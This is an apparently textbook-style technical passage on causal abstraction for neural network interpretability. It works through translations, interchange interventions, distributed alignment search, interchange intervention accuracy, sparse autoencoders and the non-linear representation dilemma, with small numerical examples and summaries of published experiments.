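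The proof needs τ to be invertible. In a preprint version of the paper, Geiger and colleagues also build new models from alignments, which can merge values, and show that this construction can fail. In their example, X is 0 or 1, Y is 2 or 3, and the mechanisms are X = 0 and Y = X + 2. The alignment keeps Y but maps both values of X to True. The construction allows a value of Y if at least one value of X would produce it, so it allows both 2 and 3. The new model therefore has two solutions, while the original has only the solution with Y = 2.

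### A rotated "and"

Geiger and colleagues illustrate translation with a small network that computes "and". The inputs X₁ and X₂ are 0 or 1, and the hidden layer rotates them by 20 degrees. With cos 20° ≈ 0.940 and sin 20° ≈ 0.342, the mechanisms are:

- Y₁ = 0.940 X₁ + 0.342 X₂
- Y₂ = −0.342 X₁ + 0.940 X₂
- Z = 1 if 1.282 Y₁ + 0.598 Y₂ = 2, and 0 otherwise

The weights in the last line are the sum and the difference of the cosine and the sine. They undo the rotation, so the weighted sum is X₁ + X₂, which is 2 only when both inputs are 1. (The coefficients here are rounded, but the test for exactly 2 needs the exact ones.) Each input has its own code in the hidden layer:

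| Input | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.342 | 0.940 |
| (1, 0) | 0.940 | −0.342 |
| (1, 1) | 1.282 | 0.598 |

The translation rotates the hidden pair back:

$$Y_1^* = 0.940\,Y_1 - 0.342\,Y_2, \qquad Y_2^* = 0.342\,Y_1 + 0.940\,Y_2.$$

The new mechanisms are Y₁* = X₁ and Y₂* = X₂, and Z is 1 if Y₁* + Y₂* = 2.

Suppose the network runs on (1, 1) and we want to change what it stores about the first input from 1 to 0. We could copy Y₁ from a run on (0, 1), or copy Y₁* and translate back. The table also shows the reverse experiment, which starts from (0, 1) and copies from (1, 1). The "Decoded" column contains Y₁* and Y₂*, the two inputs that the hidden pair encodes.

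| Base and source | Copied variable | Hidden pair | Decoded | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| (1, 1) and (0, 1) | Y₁ | (0.342, 0.598) | (0.117, 0.679) | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 1) | Y₁* | (0.342, 0.940) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Y₁ | (1.282, 0.940) | (0.883, 1.321) | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Y₁* | (1.282, 0.598) | (1, 1) | 1 |

Copying Y₁* produces the code of the intended input, because the corresponding interventional changes both neurons, whereas copying Y₁ produces a mixture that isn't the code of any input. In the first experiment the output is 0 either way, so the difference can't be seen from the output alone. In the second experiment, copying Y₁ gives 0 where "and" gives 1.

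Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use an earlier form of this network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It rotates the inputs in the other direction and answers True if the sum of the two hidden units exceeds 1.8. Copying the first unit from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives 0.598 + 0.940 = 1.538, so the network answers False when it should answer True. This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source for that unit, so a small test could easily miss it. In the rotated coordinates, all 16 combinations give the right answer.

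### Mixing variables from different layers

In the "and" network, the translation mixed only neurons in the same layer. Theorem 30 also covers translations that mix layers, but these can turn a simple chain into a cyclic model.

Take the chain A → B → C with B = A and C = B, where A is the input. Keep A, and let the new variables be B* = C and C* = B + C. This map is invertible, since C = B* and B = C* − B*. The three steps give:

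- Translate back: B = C* − B* and C = B*
- Apply the mechanisms: B becomes A, and C becomes C* − B*
- Translate forward: B* becomes C* − B*, and C* becomes A + C* − B*

The new model is therefore

$$B^* = C^* - B^*, \qquad C^* = A + C^* - B^*.$$

Each of the two variables is now a parent of the other and of itself. Without an intervention, the equations still have a unique solution for each value of A. The second equation gives B* = A, and the first then gives C* = 2A. For A = 3, the solution is (A, B*, C*) = (3, 3, 6), which is the translation of (A, B, C) = (3, 3, 3).

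Fixing B* at k removes the first mechanism and turns the second into C* = A + C* − k. No value of C* satisfies this equation if A differs from k, and every value does if A equals k.

To check Theorem 30, we need the corresponding interventional on the chain. Applied to a setting (A, B, C), the old mechanisms give B* = B and C* = A + B. Overwriting B* with k and translating back gives C = k and B = A + B − k. The last equation also has no solution if A differs from k, and it holds for every B if A equals k. With A = 3, the two models match in each case:

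| Intervention | Translated model (A, B*, C*) | Original chain (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3, 6) | (3, 3, 3) |
| Fix B* at 1 | no solution | no solution |
| Fix B* at 3 | (3, 3, s) for every s | (3, s − 3, 3) for every s |
| Fix C* at 10 | (3, 5, 10) | (3, 5, 5) |

Fixing B* at 1 is different from fixing C at 1, even though B* is just another name for C. In the original chain, the hard intervention that fixes C at 1 has the single solution (3, 3, 1). But C is also part of C*, and an intervention on B* alone has to leave the mechanism of C* in force. The interventional therefore changes B to make up for the change in C. The mechanism of C* depends on B, so each adjustment changes the value that B has to match. If we apply the edited mechanisms repeatedly, B goes from 3 to 5, 7, 9 and so on without settling.

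This also affects interchange interventions. A run on the source A = 1 gives B* = 1, but copying that value into a run on the base A = 3 leaves the model without a solution. Theorem 30 guarantees only that the original chain also has no solution after the matching interventional.

The same thing can happen when a translation mixes inputs with hidden variables. Suppose X = 0 is an input with its default value and Y = X. The translation keeps X and replaces Y with Y* = Y − X. The mechanism of Y* is then Y* = X, because the default value of X is 0. Fixing X at 5 in the translated model gives Y* = 5, which translates back to Y = 10. But running the original model on the input 5 gives Y = 5. For interchange interventions on translated variables, Geiger and colleagues require the translation to leave the values of the inputs unchanged. This translation meets that requirement, so the requirement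 is too weak. The new hidden variables should also depend on the inputs only through the old hidden variables.

A translation within one layer of a feed-forward network avoids these problems. For example, if two neurons in one layer have the mechanisms B₁ = A and B₂ = A, the same formulas give the new variables P = B₂ and S = B₁ + B₂. Their mechanisms are P = A and S = 2A, which don't form a cycle. If A is 3 and we fix P at 1, S is still 6, so B₁ is 5 and B₂ is 1. In general, the new mechanisms of a layer depend only on earlier layers, so every hard intervention leaves exactly one solution. The translation can still change the arrows between layers, as in the "and" network, where Y₁ has two parents and Y₁* has only one.

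In a transformer, the residual vectors at different positions after the same layer cannot influence each other, so a translation can mix them without creating a cycle. Mixing the outputs of attention heads in different layers can create one, because an earlier head can influence a later one.

### Abstraction after translation

A translation keeps all the detail of the original model, so it doesn't simplify the model by itself. To simplify it, we group the new variables and match the groups with the variables of a high-level model.

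For the "and" network, the high-level model has inputs P and Q, intermediate variables V₁ = P and V₂ = Q, and an output V₃ that is true if V₁ and V₂ are both true. We match Y₁* with V₁ and Y₂* with V₂, where 0 means false, 1 means true, and other values have no meaning. The high-level model is then a constructive abstraction of the translated network. Exact transformations compose, so the high-level model is also an exact transformation of the original network.

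But it isn't a constructive abstraction of the original network. V₁ and V₂ would need one neuron each, and both possible assignments fail. If Y₁ stands for V₁, copying it from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives the wrong output, as we saw. If Y₁ stands for V₂, copying it from (1, 1) into (1, 0) should make the output 1, but the weighted sum is about 1.438 and the output is 0.

The change of coordinates therefore also changes which experiments on the network test the high-level model. Fixing V₁ at false corresponds to an interventional that edits both neurons. Fixing Y₁ alone at 0.342 has no high-level counterpart, so the high-level model makes no prediction about it. Fixing both neurons at the code for (0, 1) is a hard intervention in either set of coordinates, because it sets the whole layer.

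The translated model also needs variables for whatever the high-level model ignores. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses a rotation learned from interventions to split a hidden state into three blocks, one for a count, one for a phase and one for everything else. The third block has no high-level counterpart, but without it an experimenter who changed the count couldn't reconstruct the rest of the hidden state.

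In the cholesterol example, we can translate LDL and HDL into their total and their difference without losing information. The old medical model went wrong only in the next step, when it kept the total and dropped the difference. Keeping only the difference would have given a correct model of the risk.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis is one way to choose new coordinates for a hidden vector. It takes a sample of hidden vectors and finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. If the rows of a matrix P are these directions, each of length 1, the new coordinates of a hidden vector h are Ph. If we keep every component, the transpose of P turns Ph back into h, so the map is a bijection. Researchers often keep only the first few components to compress data, but this loses information and doesn't give a translation.

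Whether this finds the right coordinates in the "and" network depends on the inputs in the sample. Suppose X₁ equals 1 in half of the sample and X₂ equals 1 in a tenth of it, independently. X₁ then varies more than X₂, and the principal components recover Y₁* and Y₂*, apart from their signs. If the four inputs are equally common, the hidden vectors vary equally in every direction, so the method can't single out one set of axes.

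If the inputs tend to be equal, for example because (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 40% of the sample, the components are proportional to the sum and the difference of X₁ and X₂. This is also a valid translation, and Theorem 30 applies to it. But if we run the network on (1, 1), replace the sum with its value on (0, 1), which is 1, and keep the difference at 0, the hidden pair encodes (0.5, 0.5). Like the mixture we got by copying Y₁, this is not one of the network's inputs.

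Geiger and colleagues write the translation with the transpose of P but define the directions as the rows of P. Taken literally, the formula applies the inverse map. With the rows (0.940, −0.342) and (0.342, 0.940), it would turn the hidden pair (1.282, 0.598) into (1.409, 0.123) instead of (1, 1). The translation is still a bijection, but the new variables aren't the principal components.

The paper also derives a translation from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a hidden vector. The first coordinates are measured along perpendicular directions that span everything the probe uses, and the remaining coordinates cover the directions it ignores. High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network itself uses the first coordinates, so an experimenter still has to test this with interventions.

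### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a hidden vector of n numbers into k features, and a decoder, which turns the features back into a hidden vector. Usually k is much larger than n. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features' absolute values, so that few features are active at once.

Geiger and colleagues write that an autoencoder with no reconstruction error gives a bijective translation, with the encoder as τ and the decoder as τ⁻¹. They add that in practice the error is never zero, so real autoencoders are only approximate transformations. But when k is larger than n, even perfect reconstruction doesn't make the translation bijective.

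Perfect reconstruction means that encoding a hidden vector and then decoding it returns the same vector. A bijection also requires that decoding any combination of feature values and then encoding the result returns the same values. A standard encoder can't achieve this when there are more features than dimensions, because its outputs occupy only a small part of the feature space.

The smallest example has a single hidden number h and two features:

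- Encoder: p = ReLU(h) and q = ReLU(−h)
- Decoder: h = p − q

Reconstruction is perfect for every h, and at most one feature is active at a time. With h = 3, the features are (p, q) = (3, 0). Suppose we set q to 2 and keep p at 3. The decoder turns (3, 2) into h = 1, which the encoder turns into (1, 0). So q is 0 again, and p has changed from 3 to 1 although we meant to preserve it.

These operations don't form an intervention algebra. When h = 3, setting q to 2 changes h to 1, and repeating the operation changes h to −1 and then to −2. The order also matters, since setting p to 5 and then q to 2 gives h = 3, while the reverse order gives h = 5.

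Restricting the feature space to the encoder's actual outputs would make the map a bijection. But p and q would no longer be separate variables, because a causal model's total settings include every combination of its variables' values, and (3, 2) would be missing. We could treat each allowed pair as one value of a single variable, but that variable would only relabel the values of h.

The autoencoder can also be inserted into the network, so that h determines p and q, and later layers receive p − q. The features are then ordinary variables, and fixing them follows both rules of an intervention algebra. But the result is a larger model, not a translation of the original, because it distinguishes (p, q) = (3, 2) from (1, 0), while the original network has only the state h = 1 for both.

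Even with as many features as dimensions, a reconstruction error of zero may not be enough for a bijective translation, because training measures the error only on hidden vectors from a sample of inputs. If h is positive for every input in the sample, the single feature p = ReLU(h) reconstructs the sample perfectly. But p is 0 for every negative h, and an intervention earlier in the network could make h negative.

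Some edits to a single feature still behave as they would in a true translation. With h = 3, setting p to 4 gives h = 4, and encoding that gives (4, 0), so p has the value we chose and q is unchanged. The problem in this example comes from activating a feature that is normally inactive when the other is active. An experimenter can test an edit to a real autoencoder's features by encoding the edited hidden vector again and checking whether the chosen feature has its new value and the others are unchanged.

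## Testing an abstraction on trained networks

Theorem 30 holds regardless of what a network has learned, so only experiments can show whether a trained network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers express a hidden state in suitable coordinates, copy part of it from one run into another, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

### Copying one coordinate between runs

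A distributed interchange intervention does this copying in the variables of a bijective translation. Take a network that computes AB + C:

- N₁ = A + B
- N₂ = A − B
- N₃ = C
- O = (N₁² − N₂²)/4 + N₃

The translation is a = (N₁ + N₂)/2, b = (N₁ − N₂)/2 and c = N₃. The base input is (2, 3, 1), with output 7, and the source input is (4, 1, 0), with output 4. To copy a from the source into the base:

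1. Run the source. Its hidden layer is (5, 3, 0).
2. Run the base as far as the hidden layer, which is (5, −1, 1).
3. Translate both. The source becomes (4, 1, 0) and the base (2, 3, 1).
4. Copy a into the base, which gives (4, 3, 1).
5. Translate back to the neurons, which gives (7, 1, 1).
6. Continue the base run from there. The output is 13.

An algorithm that multiplies its first two inputs and adds the third gives the same result, 4 × 3 + 1 = 13. Copying the value of neuron N₁ would have changed nothing, because that value is 5 in both runs. With several sources, step 4 copies a different group of coordinates from each.

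The source run only supplies a constant, here a = 4. The rest is the interventional that fixes a translated variable. In their 2023 paper on finding alignments, Geiger and colleagues write the new mechanism of the hidden layer N as

$$F_N^{\text{new}}(v) = R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_0\big(R\,F_N(v)\big) + \sum_j \mathrm{Proj}_j\big(R\,F_N(M(s_j))\big)\Big).$$

R is the translation, M(sⱼ) is the run on source j, Projⱼ keeps the coordinates that come from source j, and Proj₀ keeps all the others. The first term depends on v, so the base input still affects the result.

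The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues describes the same operation in words, but its printed formula (Definition 46) doesn't match, probably because of a slip in notation. The formula replaces every mechanism with a function of v whose right-hand side doesn't contain v, so every variable becomes a constant. If the default inputs in our example are 0, the formula fixes the neurons at (4, 4, 0) and the output at 0, whatever the base is. It gives the right numbers only if we first fix the base input in the model, which requires a new intervention for every base.

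### Distributed alignment search

We knew where a and b were because we built the network. In a trained network, someone has to find the coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for them among the rotations of a hidden layer. The researcher first chooses a high-level model, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each high-level variable. The search then starts from some orthogonal matrix R and repeats these steps:

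1. Pick a base and one or more sources.
2. Carry out the interchange intervention on the high-level model. Its output becomes the label.
3. Carry out the matching distributed interchange intervention on the network, using the current R.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, keeping it orthogonal.

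In a formula, the search minimises

$$\mathrm{Loss}(R) = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\Big(L_{\mathrm{DII}(R,s)}(b),\; H_{\mathrm{II}(s)}(b)\Big),$$

where L is the network after the distributed interchange intervention (DII) and H is the high-level model after the ordinary one (II). If the network gives the label a probability of 0.25, that pair adds 1.39 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11.

The search changes only R. The gradient passes through the network's later layers, but their weights and the high-level model stay frozen. The labels are outputs, so the search gets no direct information about what the hidden coordinates should contain. In our example, it could find (N₁ + N₂)/√2, which is √2 times a. The factor of √2 doesn't matter because translating back removes it.

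### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. It is a case of approximate transformation, which leaves three choices to the researcher. For IIA, the similarity of two outcomes is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, the distribution covers the interchange interventions under test, and the statistic is the average:

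$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\text{output of } L_i \text{ translates to the output of } H_{\omega(i)}\big]\Big].$$

If the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the two models agree on ordinary inputs.

The score depends heavily on the distribution over base and source inputs. In the 2023 version of the "and" network, copying the first hidden unit gave the wrong output for one of the 16 combinations of base and source. With equal weight on all 16, IIA is 15/16, or about 0.94. The algorithm's output changes in only four of the combinations, and on those four IIA is 0.75. If we use the worst case instead of the average, the score is 0.

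### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the hierarchical equality task, with networks that had learned to solve it perfectly. The networks had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons and received each object as a random vector. The comparison methods used groups of whole neurons. One searched through windows of neighbouring neurons, and the other took the neuron-based alignment closest to the rotation that DAS had found. The best scores in the first layer were:

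| High-level variables | DAS | Window search | Closest neurons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The best DAS score for both comparisons was only 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, compared with about 0.50 for chance. So an algorithm can describe one layer well and the next poorly, even in a network that makes no mistakes.

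A subspace with a perfect score for "are the first two objects equal?" might still store the two objects and leave the comparison to later layers. To test this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace to look for the first object. This second rotation scored at most 0.51, so the subspace seems to store the result of the comparison.

The same test gave a different result for BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. The researchers had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The high-level model had one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. DAS found both in layer 9 with a score of 1.00. But the subspace for entailment split almost perfectly (0.98) into representations of the two words. The researchers therefore call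 it a "data structure" containing two words, not a representation of their relation.

These results have some weaknesses. The scores were measured on the data used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. The nine scores printed for the window search on BERT are identical to the nine for the equality networks, so one set is probably a copying error.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS found nothing in small networks, but the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because the search had more random structure to exploit.

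### Price tags in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca has to answer "yes" if the amount is in the range and "no" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time.

Ordinary DAS needs a separate search for each size of subspace, and Alpaca's hidden vectors have 4,096 dimensions. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns the size as well. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its value comes from the source. For a variable with boundaries bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁, the weight of coordinate k is

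$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\Big)\cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\Big).$$

With boundaries at 10 and 20 and β = 1, coordinate 15 has a weight of 0.99 and coordinate 10 has a weight of 0.5. Training moves the boundaries and gradually lowers β, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. For the final evaluation, the researchers round the weights to exactly 0 or 1.

They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task. The baseline replaces the learned rotation with a random one:

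| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The whole range as one value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base input is "Is 3.50 between 1.30 and 8.55?" and the source input is "Is 2.00 between 4.00 and 8.00?" Copying the source's value for "above the lower bound", which is false, into the base should change the answer from yes to no. The first two algorithms predict such changes far better than the baseline, and the last two only slightly better. IIA can exceed the task accuracy of 0.85 because an intervention sometimes corrects a mistake.

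The transfer tests are the best evidence in the paper. A rotation trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The score was 0.83 when irrelevant text was added before the prompt, and also when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an untrained model with the same architecture. Scores reached 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most frequent answer. They could also find a subspace that made the model favour "dog" and "give". But these alignments scored 0 on every transfer test and on another untrained model. Without such tests, a score of 0.69 could easily be mistaken for partial success.

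### Benchmarks and combinations of algorithms

The early studies chose their own tasks and comparison methods. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed the tasks, the models and the pairs of base and source inputs. One part tests methods for finding a high-level variable in a hidden vector. Researchers submit a location and a translation, and the benchmark scores them on private test data. In one task, for example, the model has to work out that John gave the apple to Mary, and the private data contain names absent from the public data.

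DAS did best in this part, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS had one advantage, because it learns from the outputs that the high-level model predicts, while an autoencoder learns only to reconstruct hidden vectors. Still, the result counts against assuming that an autoencoder's features match the variables of an algorithm. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought substantial further improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark.

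A score between chance and 1 is hard to interpret. If 70% of interventions succeed, the algorithm might describe the network correctly on most inputs, or it might be misleading on all of them. Pîslar and colleagues address this by using different algorithms for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately, and by layer 11 it could find only the total. Between those layers, algorithms that add two of the numbers first had intermediate scores, and the one that starts with X + Y scored highest.

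For each algorithm, the researchers record which pairs of inputs pass the interchange test. A greedy procedure then builds groups of inputs on which one algorithm reaches a chosen score. Leftover inputs go to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in one step and so explains nothing. On a second task, evaluating logical expressions, no single algorithm covered more than half of the 64 inputs with a perfect score, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

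When the required score was only 0.8, single algorithms covered every input. So an algorithm can average 0.8 over the whole task while working perfectly on at most half of the inputs. The combined models are more precise, but the procedure picks inputs by their scores, so a group of inputs doesn't have to follow any rule that a person could state. A list of 300 inputs on which the network adds X and Y first explains less than a rule for when it does so.

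### What a perfect score leaves open

Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. That claim needs several qualifications.

A perfect score doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable. Pîslar and colleagues' trivial algorithm has a single intermediate variable, the total X + Y + Z, and scored perfectly at every layer, including layers where the three numbers were still separate. A subspace that contains all three numbers determines the total, so copying the subspace copies the total. The same thing happened with the two words in BERT. Searching inside the subspace for simpler variables can reveal the problem, but only if the researcher thinks of the right ones.

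The score also compares only outputs, while an exact transformation requires all variables to match. For example, the earlier network outputs 2a and ignores b. Suppose the high-level model also outputs 2A but has an extra variable D = A × B that does not affect the output. If we align D with b, every interchange intervention on D leaves both outputs unchanged, so IIA is 1 even though the network never multiplies A and B. Comparing outputs as labels also hides differences in probability. If an intervention lowers the probability of "yes" from 99% to 51%, the answer still counts as "yes".

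The score also doesn't cover every hidden state, because the test leaves out values that no input produces, as in the hand-built equality network. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, meaning false or true. We then can't infer from a perfect score what happens if someone steers the coordinate to 0.5 or 7.

Finally, success on a sample may not extend to other inputs. In the price task, prices to the cent give about 250 million prompts and about 6 × 10¹⁶ pairs of base and source, too many to check. If 1,000 randomly chosen interventions that weren't used to train the rotation all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of interventions from the same distribution fail. This bound doesn't apply to a different distribution. Nor does it apply to the training pairs, which the rotation matrix could overfit because it has 16.8 million entries.

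### Hidden states that no input produces

Interchange interventions can combine values that never occur together in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural hidden states of some class fill a disc of radius 1, with positions measured from its centre. If the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1), copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre.

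The general proof shows that the same thing eventually happens with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The "and" network shows why the choice of coordinates matters. Its four hidden states are the corners of a tilted square, so copying a neuron's value usually produces a state that isn't one of the four. After the rotation, the square's sides are parallel to the axes, and copying a coordinate always produces one of the corners.

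Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models, testing Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders, and a method that shifts hidden states by the average difference between two groups. They compared the edited states with the natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than in a baseline that compared the natural states with themselves. So a learned rotation doesn't guarantee natural states, even when the intervention has the expected effect on behaviour.

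Leaving the natural range isn't always a problem. If the next layer computes only N₁ + N₂, adding 1 to N₁ and subtracting 1 from N₂ changes nothing later. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 2 to 7 has no effect either. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless, but add that this depends on the claim being tested. The first edit, for example, would spoil a measurement of how much N₁ contributes to the sum.

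In other cases, an unnatural state can activate a part of the network that is normally inactive, and the result can look like a confirmation. Here is a small example. Inputs of class A give the hidden state (h₁, h₂) = (1, 0), and inputs of class B give (0, 1). The next layers are:

- G = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)
- the answer is A if h₁ − h₂ + 2G is above 0, and B otherwise

G is 0 on every input, so the network normally classifies by comparing h₁ with h₂. Copying h₁ from an A input into a B input gives (1, 1), which makes G equal to 1 and changes the answer to A. Copying h₁ from a B input into an A input gives (0, 0), and the answer becomes B. So h₁ has a perfect IIA as a representation of the class, while h₂ scores 0.50. Without G, both would score 0.75, so the apparent difference between them comes entirely from G, which is never active on real inputs.

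DAS can create this problem through its choice of direction. Grant and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Makelov and colleagues, who combined a direction that later layers ignore with one that affects behaviour but is normally constant. Suppose u is the component along the first direction and varies between inputs, while w is the component along the second and is normally 0. If the base has u = 0 and the source has u = 2, copying the source's component along (1, 1)/√2 changes the base from (u, w) = (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output changes because w is 1, although neither u nor w explains any difference between the network's ordinary outputs.

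Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss, the *counterfactual latent loss*, to keep edited states closer to natural ones. In the Alpaca setting, it reduced the divergence between the two without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. A second version applies only to the directions that carry the high-level variables. On synthetic tasks, it improved interventions outside the training distribution. They describe this as a first step.

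In the two-class example, copying h₁ − h₂ and leaving h₁ + h₂ unchanged also gives a perfect score, but it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which is a natural state. A penalty on divergence therefore favours this alignment over copying h₁ alone, although the ordinary loss may not distinguish the two.

But some correct interventions have to put the network in states that no input produces. In the network for absolute differences, no input makes H₁ and H₂ both positive. To test them as separate variables, an experimenter has to be able to set H₁ to 2 while H₂ is 4, and a penalty on unnatural states discourages that intervention.

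## How much a free choice of coordinates can prove

Distributed alignment search is limited to rotations, but the theory allows any invertible map as a translation. Two different algorithms can therefore both describe the same network exactly.

### Two algorithms for one hidden state

Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons, x₁ and x₂, copy the inputs, and it outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, so it computes "x₁ and x₂". Here are two algorithms for the same task:

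- Algorithm A stores x₁ and x₂, and outputs "x₁ and x₂".
- Algorithm B stores P, which is 1 if x₁ equals x₂ and 0 otherwise, and Q = x₁. It outputs "P and Q".

Algorithm B is correct because two equal inputs whose first member is 1 must both be 1.

| Hidden state (x₁, x₂) | (P, Q) | Output |
|---|---|---:|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

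Each hidden state maps to a different pair (P, Q), so the map is invertible. We can extend it to all pairs of real numbers by setting Q = x₁, with P = x₂ if x₁ > 0.5 and P = 1 − x₂ otherwise. Algorithm B is then an exact abstraction of the network under this translation, and algorithm A is an exact abstraction under the identity map.

The algorithms give different outputs when we change only the stored first input. Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1). Copying x₁ in algorithm A gives (1, 0), with output 0. Copying Q in algorithm B leaves P at 1, so the output is 1. The network matches both, because the two interventions correspond to different edits of its neurons, one producing the hidden state (1, 0) and the other (1, 1). No interchange intervention can therefore provide evidence against either algorithm. A penalty on unnatural states doesn't help distinguish them, since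 the edits for algorithm B produce only the four hidden states in the table.

Linearity does separate them. The identity map is linear, but P is not. Every linear function f, with or without an added constant, satisfies f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0), and for P the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.

No other linear coordinates work for algorithm B. Suppose some linear coordinate did carry P. Run the network on the base (1, 0), copy that coordinate from each of the four inputs in turn, and let S(s) be the value of x₁ + x₂ after copying from source s. Because every step is linear,

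$$S(0,0) + S(1,1) = S(0,1) + S(1,0).$$

Q is 1 in the base, so algorithm B predicts the output 1 for the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both terms on the left must then be above 1.5, and their sum above 3. For the other two sources, B predicts 0, so the sum on the right can be at most 3 and the two sides can't be equal.

If another network stored P and Q in its neurons, the same argument would rule out algorithm A instead. So we can distinguish these two networks if we allow only linear translations, but not if we allow unrestricted ones.

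### A theorem covering most algorithms

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this situation is common. Under five assumptions, an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network after some invertible translation within each layer. "Exact" here covers all interchange interventions, including those whose source runs contain interventions of their own. The assumptions are:

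- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be put in a numbered list. Strings of tokens and digital images qualify, but vectors of arbitrary real numbers don't.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the later layers give that answer without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that fits the layers, with at least one neuron left over per layer.
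- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

The abstract summarises this as mapping any network to any algorithm, but the last assumption limits the theorem to algorithms with the same input–output behaviour as the network.

The proof constructs the translation. Here is the idea for an algorithm with one intermediate variable V and a layer of two neurons:

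1. Number the inputs, and give the hidden state of input k the code (k, k). The first coordinate will stand for V. It identifies the input, so it determines what V is on that input.
2. Copying the first coordinate from input j into a run on input k gives the code (j, k). No input has this code, so we are still free to choose which hidden state it translates back to.
3. Work out what the algorithm outputs when V comes from input j and everything else from input k. Some hidden state makes the network give that output. Since the network is continuous, so do all hidden states close enough to it, and there is always an unused one. Let (j, k) translate back to that state.
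4. Extend the map to all remaining hidden states.

The translation is in effect a lookup table of answers. With the 81 inputs of the shapes task, it would have 6,480 entries for mixed codes, and the algorithm supplies the answer in each, so the network only has to output it.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that different inputs produce different hidden states. Without it, the hidden state may have lost a distinction that the algorithm needs, and no translation can restore it. The result also requires that every answer be reachable, which is plausibly true of most networks. Language models could fail this requirement in theory, because their last layer may be too narrow to make every token the most likely one, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

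Some networks do map different inputs to the same hidden state. The hand-built equality network has the same first-hidden-layer values for all three equal pairs, so no translation of that layer can recover which object came first. The network for absolute differences has the hidden state (2, 0) for both (5, 3) and (4, 2).

For transformers, Sutter and colleagues prove that random initial weights keep all inputs distinct with probability 1, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The proof doesn't cover trained weights. In their trained networks for hierarchical equality, they found no two identical hidden states among 1.28 million random inputs, and repeating the search ten times gave the same result. The closest hidden states in the first layer were about 0.0006 apart for inputs with the same two comparison results, and 0.011 apart for inputs with different results. A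 translation can use such small differences in principle, but it may be hard to learn one that does.

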